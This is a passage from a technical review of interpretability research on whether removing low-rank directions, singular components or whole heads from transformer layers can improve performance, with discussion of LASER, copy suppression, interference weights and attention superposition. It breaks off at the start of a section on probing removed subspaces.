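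Their main test used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as what someone's mother tongue is. Reducing one matrix raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Some of GPT-J's other results were:

| Task | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, cut | Loss on answers, intact | Loss on answers, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 5.78 | 5.05 |
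| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8% | 65.9% | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| FEVER (is a claim true?) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Bias in Bios (a person's gender) | 70.9% | 97.5% | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| HotPotQA (long, open-ended answers) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 3.40 | 3.39 |

The gender task had the largest gain in accuracy, yet its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the correct label fell from about 2% to about 1.5%. Accuracy could still improve because, for tasks with a few possible labels, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct label more probability than any other label. The model put nearly all of its probability on words that were not labels, and the cut changed which of two unlikely labels ranked higher. A small shift toward the correct label can raise this kind of accuracy a lot.

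GPT-J became slightly worse at predicting general text. Sharma and colleagues measured its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after a cut to an MLP input matrix and to 4.9 after a cut to an MLP output matrix. These are increases in loss of about 0.04 and 0.02 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

LASER is weak evidence about attention heads. On CounterFact, the gains came mainly from reducing MLP matrices in later layers. Reducing early MLP matrices hurt performance, and the effect became positive around layer 20. The query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers could lose much of their rank without much damage, but the gains were small, and Sharma and colleagues left these matrices out of their wider search. They also reduced each attention matrix across all the heads in a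 layer at once, so dropping its smallest singular components doesn't remove a fixed number of dimensions from any one head.

### What the discarded pieces produced alone

Sharma and colleagues then did the opposite on questions whose answers LASER had corrected, dropping the large pieces of the matrix and keeping only the small ones. The intact model had usually answered these questions with a common word such as "the". With only the small pieces, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind. For example, it gave Portuguese instead of Russian as the original language of the film *Hussar Ballad*, and goalkeeper instead of quarterback as the position of the American football player Mike Holmgren.

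They suggest that the large and small pieces conflict by raising the scores of different answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the large pieces contribute 3 to the score of "Dutch", 0 to "French" and 2 to "the", while the small pieces contribute 0, 3 and 2. The totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the model outputs "the", even though it isn't the top answer in either set of pieces. Without the small pieces, "Dutch" has the highest score.

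LASER helped most with facts that appear rarely in the training data, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that it removes noise covering weakly learned facts. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the method from matrices to larger arrays, also describes the cut as denoising. But removing the small pieces raised the loss on general text, which it should not have done if they were only noise. An appendix to *The Truth is in There* also reports that the best layer to cut differs from task to task, which would be unexpected if some layers were simply noisy.

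In the same appendix, accuracy first rises and then falls as more components are removed. Removing the layer entirely sometimes gave higher accuracy than leaving the matrix at full rank, but lower accuracy than the low-rank version. In those cases, the full matrix hurt accuracy on the task even though its largest components helped.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports results consistent with LASER's and offers a more specific explanation. After the MLP layers are truncated, the model infers the answer from the context instead of predicting a generic word. On this account, the MLP layers favor words that usually come next, which helps with most text but interferes when the prompt calls for a particular name. That would explain why truncation improves the answers but slightly worsens the general loss.

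### Leaving out part of a filter head's query

Results on the singular directions of attention heads address the question more directly. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked for the fruit. In some middle-layer heads, which they call filter heads, the query at the last token encodes the condition "is a fruit". When they copied these queries into a run on another list, where the question asked for a vehicle, the model often picked the fruit from the new list. The share of cases in which this works, which they call "causality", was 0.863 for the 79 filter heads together.

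To test whether the whole query was necessary, they split each head's QK matrix into singular directions, ignoring the rotary position encoding. They then trained a mask to select which directions to copy across all the model's heads. Copying every selected direction gave a causality of 0.627. Leaving out those from layer 52 onward raised it to 0.811, and copying only those in filter heads gave 0.766. They also tested a related task that they had not used for the selection, finding the person with a given profession, where the three figures were 0.420, 0.773 and 0.752.

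Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the late directions may introduce noise. But this experiment didn't delete any directions, since those left out of the copy kept the values they had on the new prompt. Leaving them out improved the success rate of the researchers' intervention, which is a different measure from the head's score, the model's accuracy or its loss on general text.

The late directions may also have hurt performance because some of them carried accurate information about the first prompt that was wrong for the new one. In another experiment, copying the residual stream from a layer after the 60th carried over the first prompt's final answer. The copied queries also sometimes carried the position of the first prompt's answer in its list, so the model picked the item at that position in the new list. Averaging the queries over several versions of the first prompt, with the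 answer in different positions, raised causality by 7 to 10 points. The test of singular directions did not use this averaging, so the late directions may still have carried such information.

Another possible cause is that the mask overfitted. Training selected the late directions because they raised the target item's score on the training examples, but these directions lowered causality on the evaluation examples.

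### Turning directions and heads down

Another option is to weaken a direction instead of removing it. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) does this in vision transformers that are part of a system for matching images to text. The method finds the principal components of each head's output to the residual stream and learns a multiplier for each one, to bring the image's representation closer to the right text. These components are dimensions of the head in this report's sense, because a head can write along at most d directions. The study reports that the method improved the match by emphasising components relevant to the task and damping the others.

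Which components are relevant depends on the task. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which includes a later account of the method, mentions heads that specialise in letters, seasons and greyscale textures. A component that responds to letters could interfere with guessing the season of a photograph but be essential for reading a sign. Because the method raises some multipliers while lowering others, a better match does not by itself show that the damped components were harmful. Reweighting also cannot add missing components, and the 2024 study predicts a significant drop in performance where the heads have none relevant to the task.

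Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, applied multipliers to whole heads. They gave each head a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates to raise the probability of the correct text on a task. The difficulty is that a gate can end up near 1 either because the head helps or because it makes no difference. They therefore continued the training in two separate runs, one with a slight pressure to open the gates and one with a slight pressure to close them:

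| Role | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

They tested these labels on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. Removing heads with high interference scores raised the probability of the correct text, as the labels predict. (They removed the heads from a model with the other gates already in place, so the result does not directly show what each removal would do to an intact model.)

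The labels were unstable, however. Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. On the syntax task, between 51% and 59% of a model's heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but at most 0.2% did so in all ten. Even in mathematics, where the roles were most stable, at most 1.3% of any model's heads interfered in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For instance, two heads might make the same correction and overshoot together. Removing either one would then help, but removing the other as well would hurt. The same could be true of two dimensions within a head, in which case each would be harmful only while the other was present.

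### Removing three heads from an intact model

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal improves an otherwise intact model, using three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured accuracy on a discovery set, usually of 2,000 questions. They took the ten most promising heads and tried all 175 ways of removing one, two or three of them. They then tested the best of these on questions they had not used in the search.

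SmolLM3's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. All twelve combinations of model and task improved, by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | MBPP (writing code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.35 | 1.29 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 2.14 | 1.63 | 1.8 |
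| Number of test questions | 1,000 | 3,270 | 10,042 | 500 |

Some of these gains are too small to mean much alone. SmolLM3 solved eight more of the 500 MBPP problems, which could easily be chance. It also answered 131 more of the 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly, which is far more than chance would produce. The overall pattern is also unlikely to be chance, because if the selected cuts had been as likely to hurt as to help on new questions, all twelve would have helped only about once in 4,096 tries.

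The experiment ablated whole heads, including all their dimensions in both circuits. The result shows that these heads were lowering accuracy on these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the harm came from a few dimensions or all of them. It also doesn't show what the heads were doing. For example, a head would count as harming arithmetic if it led the model to write correct answers in a form that the scorer rejects. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ablation measures an effect without revealing the computation behind it.

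### Why would training leave something harmful in place?

The studies offer three explanations: noise, competition between answers or tasks, and interference.

Noise can lower accuracy without favouring any particular wrong answer. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by 1 point on average, and normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 is added to that lead. The model is then right 69% of the time. Removing three quarters of the noise's variance raises this to 84%. But a trained model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so "noise" can only mean variation unrelated to the right answer on this task. That variation still depends on something in the prompt, which may matter for another task.

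Nguyen and colleagues worked out how competition between tasks could produce a harmful head. In their simplified attention model, the best multiplier for an input feature U is 0 on task A, where U is irrelevant, and some number a on task B. The model can only have one multiplier for U, so training on both tasks produces a/2. With a = 2, the multiplier is 1, and each task has an average squared error of 1.

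They then prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each feature in one of the model's three heads. The head that gets U has a 4 in 9 chance of holding neither of the two features that the tasks use separately. If so, removing that head lowers task A's error from 1 to 0 but raises task B's from 1 to 4, so the average error rises from 1 to 2. Removing a head can therefore improve one task even when the model has reached the best possible compromise between the two.

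This shows that successful training can leave harmful heads in place, but not that they arise this way in language models. In the simplified model, the inputs for A and B look different, but the architecture can't use this difference to treat U differently in the two tasks. A transformer with many layers might often be able to. There is some evidence of competition in real models, however. Nguyen and colleagues cite Held and Yang, who improved multilingual models on one language by removing heads that interfered with it, and Jin and colleagues, who removed heads involved in conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the information in its prompt.

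Models may also resolve some of this competition themselves. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) explains how models learn from examples in a prompt as the removal of information that the task doesn't need. The study imitates this removal with low-rank filters, using the share of covariance outside a filter's rank as a lower bound on the information removed. It also identifies what it calls denoising heads. On this account, what the filter removes is still information, even though the current task doesn't need it.

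### Interference weights

A model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This causes interference, in which a connection that the model needs between two features can create unwanted connections between others. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for these unwanted connections in a model small enough to examine thoroughly, with one layer, four heads of 64 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They report the results in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread.

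They rewrote the model as a set of virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit, such as an input token, on another, such as the score of an output token, and one computes it by multiplying the matrices that lie between them. This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output, which they estimate as

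½ · E[Var_p(a)]

where a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, p is the model's probability for each of those tokens, and E is an average over the training text. A weight that adds the same amount to every score has an effectiveness of zero, and so, very nearly, does one that raises only tokens the model considers almost impossible. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the loss rises and negative if the loss falls. Interference weights are those that are either ineffective or harmful.

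For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest virtual weight directly connecting "IN" to an output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. In most contexts the other paths override it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token.

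The example also shows that disagreement inside a model is not necessarily a fault. The MLP path, the attention path, and the direct path from the input each give their highest score to a different wrong token. The model still predicts "E", the right answer, because all three paths give it a fairly high score. Sharma and colleagues blame the same way of combining scores for GPT-J's answer "the". Here, removing a path because its top token is wrong could spoil the correct prediction.

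Most virtual weights were nearly irrelevant. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on held-out text by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Turner and colleagues find this unsurprising, since training puts strong pressure on the most consequential weights to be right and does little to correct those that barely affect the output.

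In these results, pruning by effectiveness made loss on general text slightly worse. Removing only the harmful weights might improve it, but identifying them takes a lot of computation even in a model this small. Nearly half of a random sample of 7,765 weights had a positive average helpfulness, so the harmful weights are thoroughly mixed in with helpful ones.

Removing dimensions from a head cannot separate its helpful virtual weights from its harmful ones. In this model, each head has about 21 million virtual weights that link input tokens and positions to output tokens (5,120 × 4,096). Each weight is a sum of 64 terms, one for each dimension of the head, so removing a dimension alters all 21 million. As Turner and colleagues note, removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. If a dimension is harmful on some task because of interference,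 it probably also carries connections that the model needs elsewhere.

### Lucky cuts and hidden costs

When many cuts are tested, some will improve accuracy by luck. Suppose that removing a head changes 100 answers out of 2,000, and that each change is equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong. The net gain then has a standard deviation of 10 questions, or half a percentage point. Across 576 such heads, the number in SmolLM3, the largest apparent gain would be about 1.5 points. Several of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues report are no larger than this, so it matters that they measured them on new questions. Sharma and colleagues also tested on new questions.

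Testing on held-out questions rules out a lucky choice of heads, but it can't show that those particular heads mattered. Perhaps removing almost any three heads would make a model terser, and terser answers score better. Removing random heads as well would test this. Sen Sharma and colleagues made this comparison for their filter heads. Accuracy on the list task dropped to 22.5% without the filter heads, compared with 99.6% without 79 random heads. But they used only questions that the intact model had answered correctly, so removing heads could not have improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compare each model that has heads removed with the intact one. Their search already measures the effect of removing every head alone, and the spread of those effects would show how unusual the selected heads are.

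Inside a head, removing a random subspace of the same dimension is a poor control when the cut is large. If a cut keeps 3 directions out of 128, the random cut also keeps 3, which on average hold only 3/128 of the squared length of any given query. The random cut would disable the head, so doing better than that only shows that the 3 directions kept by the original cut are good ones. To test whether the other 125 contain something harmful, one could keep those 3 and compare removing a few suspect directions from the 125 with removing equally many random ones from the same 125.

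A cut may also harm performance that the test doesn't measure. After LASER's cut, GPT-J answered more questions correctly but predicted its training text slightly worse. The theory of Nguyen and colleagues implies a larger loss on whichever task needs the conflicting feature, but their table gives each cut's accuracy only on the task for which they chose it. We therefore don't know whether SmolLM3 got worse at reading or coding when its arithmetic improved.

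A gain that passes these checks suggests that the removed part was not empty. It does not prove that the part carried information, because removing dimensions can also help by changing the overall scale of a head's scores, as a later section discusses. LASER provides stronger evidence, because the discarded pieces produced recognisable answers when run alone. The closest equivalent test for an attention head would be to keep only the removed subspace and see what the head attends to and copies, both on the original task and on other kinds of text.

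## What do the removed dimensions do on other inputs?

A head can lose a subspace and still do a task equally well for three reasons. It may need the subspace only on other inputs, the subspace may duplicate what the kept one does, or the model may never read the subspace at all. Two experiments would help to tell these cases apart:

| The removed subspace... | Removing it, tested on other text | Keeping only it, tested on the original task |
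|---|---|---|
| serves other inputs | Does harm | The head fails |
| duplicates the kept subspace | Does little | The head still works |
| goes unread | Does nothing | The head fails |

In practice, a subspace may fit more than one row. For example, it might duplicate the kept part on one kind of text and perform a separate function on another.

Duplication is easy to miss because the softmax saturates. Suppose the kept and removed parts of a head each score the right token 4 points above the only other token. Attention to the right token is then 0.9997 with both parts, 0.98 with either one alone, and 0.5 with neither. Removing one part barely changes the attention, even though that part alone is enough to produce 0.98.

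Showing that the model never reads a subspace is harder, since any test covers a limited set of texts. In the OV circuit, W_O writes almost everything it receives into the residual stream, so we need to test whether later layers respond to it. A null result on ordinary text could just mean that the head rarely puts anything in the subspace. A better test would be to write something new into the subspace and check whether the output changes.

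### A head with three jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text. One example is an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model. Earlier work had found that this head helps the model compute line width by attending from one newline to a previous one.

The head also does two things unrelated to line width. The tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also links the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Together with the line-width behaviour, these account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

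Different-looking tokens can produce similar activations, so what look like three behaviours of the head could be one. To check, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the queries, the keys and the outputs. In each analysis, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few components. They had labelled the points by simple rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the PCA.

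Luger and colleagues treat this as a way of generating hypotheses, not as a test. Two behaviours can separate along high-variance directions that have no effect on the attention score, or overlap in the first few components but separate in later ones. They would like to see someone try a more direct test, which would be to find weights for three new heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head.

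Separate clusters also don't show that each behaviour has its own dimensions, because three clusters can differ along just two directions. The variation within each cluster, such as the width of the current line, could lie along directions that all three behaviours share. One could test this by removing the directions that the head doesn't need for line width and checking whether "776" still attends to "1".

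An attention head can write along as many directions as it has dimensions. Luger and colleagues point out that it can therefore do unrelated jobs and write their results along different directions, so that later layers can distinguish them without help from other heads. A neuron in an MLP writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head separates unrelated jobs in this way.

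### One broad job

A head can use the removed dimensions on other inputs even if it has only one function. Luger and colleagues also studied a head in a middle layer of Haiku that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In PCA, its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters.

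The head's attention scores on other text were split into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token attended to. On a multiple-choice question, "about to say an answer" at the attending token matched "correct answer" at the other. On a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, entirely different features were active, but the head again found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

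They then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that the weights map to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked content as relevant. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, so the key weights make them similar. When Luger and colleagues did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

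If the head maps many signs of relevance to similar keys, the dimensions it uses for multiple-choice questions should matter for dialogues too. But Luger and colleagues also suspect that this single function may need many dimensions. A set of similar questions would then use only a few of them, and the rest would appear unused. That could explain why Chinchilla's three directions worked less well on random labels, although Chinchilla's heads may work differently.

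The evidence for a single job is weak. Luger and colleagues call the idea their "best guess", based on a handful of examples, and they don't have a description of the job precise enough to test on every example.

### The same job for every word

There is better evidence that head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small has largely one function. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that it stops the model from repeating words at the wrong moment. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. Researchers working on narrow tasks had noticed this kind of head only because it lowered the right answer's score.

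The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. Attending to a token should lower that token's score, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. The head should also attend to earlier copies of a token the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues compared the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary and found that the predicted token's own key scored highest in 95.7% of cases.

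They then deleted everything the head does apart from copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own score, and they replaced the rest with an average. They measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart:

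share explained = 1 − (KL with only copy suppression left) / (KL with the head's direct effect ablated)

On a large sample of web text like GPT-2's training data, the share was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head reads from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in what the head writes. Some of this could be a second function, and some could be copy suppression that the test excludes, such as lowering the scores of words related to the repeated one.

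This experiment keeps a different output direction for each token, so it doesn't reduce the head to a fixed subspace. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the head has 64 dimensions, so the directions for different words must overlap, and together they probably span much of the head's output space. In prompts about Mary and John, only the directions for those two names matter. A researcher who kept only those two directions could remove most of the head without affecting the task, but the head would no longer suppress most other words.

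### Masks over singular directions

Ahmad and colleagues use their trained masks to look for separate functions inside a head. With b_Q and b_K as the query and key biases, the matrix that they decompose for the QK circuit is

```
A_QK = | b_Q · b_K     b_Qᵀ W_K |
       | W_Qᵀ b_K      W_Qᵀ W_K |
```

The extra row and column correspond to the constant 1 appended to each residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, the QK matrix has rank 64, and the matching OV matrix has rank 65 because the output bias adds another direction.

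Each singular piece, σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, has its own mask value m_k. In the QK circuit, the mask simply shrinks the piece. In the OV circuit and the MLPs, the piece receives

m_k x + (1 − m_k) x′

where x is the activation on the real prompt and x′ is the activation on the corrupted one.

Training all the masks together minimises

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ_k m_k

where p and p_m are the predictions of the original and the masked model, and the weight λ is 0.00015.

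On the task with the two names, the masks removed about 91% of the directions in GPT-2's heads and MLPs, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she" to match a name, they removed about 97%, and accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.75. The model's predictions also matched the original's much better with the learned masks than when it kept the directions with the largest singular values or a random set.

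### Several functions in head 9 of layer 9?

Ahmad and colleagues then examined individual directions that the masks had kept. In head 9 of layer 9, one of GPT-2's mover heads, they read four QK directions as follows:

| Singular direction | Proposed function |
|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Attend to the first token of the text |
| 16 | Avoid the second mention of a name |
| 51 | Favour names, especially early ones, over repeated mentions |

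Along direction 16, a repeated name scores 2.31 points lower on average than its first mention. This helps the head select Mary over John, since John appears twice.

They conclude that the head performs several functions in orthogonal subspaces, but the directions could be parts of one computation. All of these readings come from prompts for the same task, and directions 16 and 51 both steer the head away from repeated names. The line-width head gives stronger evidence of unrelated functions, because its three behaviours occur on different kinds of text.

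Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish the causal role of each direction. They also note that a mask trained on one task can miss structure in the model that the task's dataset never uses.

The training objective also prevents the masks from revealing directions that harm performance. For example, if the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the only wrong answer 0.4, removing a harmful direction might change these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the original would then be 0.31, while closing the mask would otherwise lower the loss by only 0.00015, so training would keep the direction. The study's lower accuracy after masking is also not evidence that the removed directions were helpful, because the objective does not depend on whether answers are right.

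A mask near zero can also be misleading. In the pronoun task, the mask is almost exactly zero for a direction in the OV circuit of head 7 in layer 11, but this direction has a large singular value, 22.07, and raises the scores of words such as "her" and "herself". Its activation averages 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women.

Ahmad and colleagues explain that the direction doesn't help distinguish the two pronouns. But it still adds a vector of length about 17 (the singular value times the activation) to the residual stream, whoever the prompt is about. Closing its mask has little effect because the corrupted prompt supplies nearly the same activation. Setting the direction to zero would remove a constant push toward "her", which could change many predictions. The model may therefore be using a direction that the mask marks as removable.

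Another of their experiments suggests that the directions they picked out are not the only ones that carry gender. They replaced the activations of a few pronoun directions with averages from prompts about the other gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. This switched 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". To switch all of them, they had to make the change five times as large. Other directions or components may duplicate the gender information.

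### One behaviour in several heads

Duplication may also extend across heads. Attention superposition is the idea that the natural units of attention, each of which attends to one thing and moves one kind of information, don't line up with heads. A unit may be spread over several heads, each of which may contain parts of many units. Each head's share of a behaviour could then be too small to notice when a researcher removes it alone.

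Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*, Anthropic, 2025) trained 100,000 features to replace an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature moves one kind of information between tokens and could use any weighted combination of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. In a second version, each feature had to use a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens with no obvious relation.

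A more flexible replacement should fit better, because it can do everything the restricted one can. The result is informative because of the size of the gap and the worse quality of the single-head features. Jermyn and colleagues describe the result as a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition, and ask readers to treat the update as preliminary.

They also looked at how many output dimensions each behaviour needs. They grouped features that use the same heads in the same proportions, because these could be parts of one larger behaviour. The group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, so there is probably no typical number of dimensions per job. If heads had two distinct kinds of job, narrow ones that need a single dimension and broad copying that needs many, the groups should have come in two sizes.

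*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach, Lorsa, that also learns where to attend. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 units trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Each unit reads and writes along a single direction, and 64 units are active at any token.

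About a quarter of the learned units are spread over several of the original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" when an earlier passage suggests that it comes next, draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. Removing the relevant dimension from head 0 alone would leave roughly half of this behaviour in place, so the test should remove the directions from both heads at once. The same applies to GPT-2's inhibition heads, where four heads do similar work.

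These units come from a model trained to imitate attention, so the original model may not use them. Luger and colleagues, writing a year after Anthropic's update, still suspect that attention superposition exists but say that nobody has confirmed an example in a real language model. Some apparent examples don't qualify. Several heads work together to track line width, for instance, but each one can be understood by itself.

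Both approaches had trouble reducing the QK circuit. He et al. found that their replacement did markedly worse when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the original's, so they kept all 64 dimensions and had groups of units share them. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild a head's attention pattern from pairs of single query and key directions, but they got a good match only when the number of active pairs was close to the head dimension.

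This may be compatible with Franco and Crovella's finding that a score in GPT-2 often needs only a few terms. They explained one score at a time, in cases where the head was firing, while Jermyn and colleagues had to reproduce whole attention patterns. A head may need few dimensions to give one token a high score but many more to keep all the others low. Jermyn and colleagues also consider the possibility that their training method was at fault.

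### A subspace that no task claims

The evidence so far concerns directions that researchers have assigned to some behaviour. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a linear transformation that divides a network's activations into one part for each of two functions and a third, unassigned part for everything else.

Saha and colleagues did their main ablations on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and have no attention, and did not ablate attention heads in any experiment. The networks had to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus in one task and report which of two stimuli was stronger in another. The researchers set one part of the hidden state to zero at every step, measured accuracy on both tasks, and scored how much each ablation damaged that part's own task and spared the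 other. In networks with a tanh activation function, dividing the hidden state by individual neurons scored 0.00, dividing it after a rotation scored 0.37, and dividing it after a general linear transformation scored 0.47.

The higher score for the general transformation matters for any method that defines the removed subspace as everything orthogonal to the kept one. If the directions for two functions are not orthogonal, such a method can leave part of one function in the subspace meant for the other. The pattern was similar in an image model, where Saha and colleagues separated an image's content from its artistic style. They tested the separation by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours within each part had the same content or style, and did not ablate anything.

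Saha and colleagues report that the unassigned part can contain or support information relevant to the tasks, and that this information appears to be shared between the tasks or redundant. They leave its organisation for future work. Removing the unassigned part should hurt both tasks if its information is shared, meaning that both need it and have it nowhere else, but do little harm if the information is redundant, meaning that one of the assigned parts has a copy.

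The result shows that a method built to find a task's directions can leave out a part of the network that matters for that task. Whether this happens inside attention heads is an open question.

### Writing into directions the model barely uses

Some removed dimensions may hold very little on ordinary inputs but still be able to affect the output. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It uses prefix tuning to teach a model to solve problems without changing its weights. Prefix tuning adds a few extra keys and values at every layer, as if the prompt had begun with additional tokens, and trains these vectors directly. Since the values don't come from applying W_V to real text, they can point in any direction.

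In LLaMA-2 7B, Gupta and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the original model's values occupy in each head of the final layer. They counted the singular directions needed to hold 90% of the squared size of the values on a mathematics problem. Most heads needed fewer than half of their dimensions. They then measured how much of the trained prefix values lay outside this subspace:

‖V_P − ΠV_P‖ / ‖V_P‖

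where V_P contains the prefix values and Π projects them onto the occupied subspace. The result was typically 70–90%, which they take as a sign that training exploits directions the original model barely uses.

However, random vectors would give much the same result. If the occupied subspace fills a fraction f of a head's dimensions, a random vector has on average a fraction 1 − f of its squared length outside that subspace, so the ratio is about √(1 − f). This is 0.71 for f = 0.5 and 0.87 for f = 0.25. The observed range is therefore roughly what we would expect if training did not favor unused directions. The range does show that training did not confine the prefix to the directions the model normally uses.

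The prefixes change what the model does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they raised accuracy 44.8 points above the best result from putting worked examples in the prompt. The final representations also spread over more directions than in models that Gupta and colleagues trained in other ways. But the prefix acts at every layer and changes the attention pattern as well as the values, so neither result shows that the part outside the occupied subspace was responsible. Projecting the prefix values onto the occupied subspace and measuring accuracy again would test this.

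If accuracy fell, it would show that later layers can respond to directions that are nearly empty on ordinary mathematics problems, but not that those directions had carried information before. Removing them permanently would then take away capacity that later training could have used. The directions might also carry information on other kinds of text, since Gupta and colleagues measured the values only on mathematics problems.

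### Why a narrow test can miss the difference

McDougall and colleagues warn that explanations based on narrow sets of prompts can mislead researchers when they don't generalise, which is partly why the team studied a head on general web text.

Another head in Haiku shows how large the gap can be. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This happens because a country's query and the keys of its own cities point in partly opposite directions (average cosine similarity −0.47), while the similarity to foreign cities is close to zero.

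On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. Some of the examples that activated it had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places were in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. If a researcher kept only the directions that separate countries from their own cities, the reduced head might do very well on the 185 sentences but lose everything else the original head does.

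Testing on general text helps, but an average can hide rare, severe damage. If losing a behaviour raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0002 nats. Looking at the tokens where the reduced and intact heads differ most is more informative. For the copy suppression head, the 5% of predictions that it affected most accounted for half of its total benefit to the model's loss.

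Even then, examples can miss a rule's boundary. In the line-width head, everything Luger and colleagues saw suggested that the rule for years covered 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

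## If a probe can read information in the removed dimensions, does the model use it?

Suppose a researcher keeps three directions of a head's 128-dimensional keys and wants to know whether the other 125 carry some property, such as whether a noun is plural. The usual method is to train a probe. The researcher runs the model on labelled text, records the key k at each noun, and projects out the kept directions to get (I − P)k, where P is the projection onto those directions. A linear probe predicts "plural" when w · (I − P)k + b is positive, with w and b fitted to part of the data. If the probe is clearly more accurate on the rest of the data than always guessing the more common label, the property can be decoded from the removed subspace.

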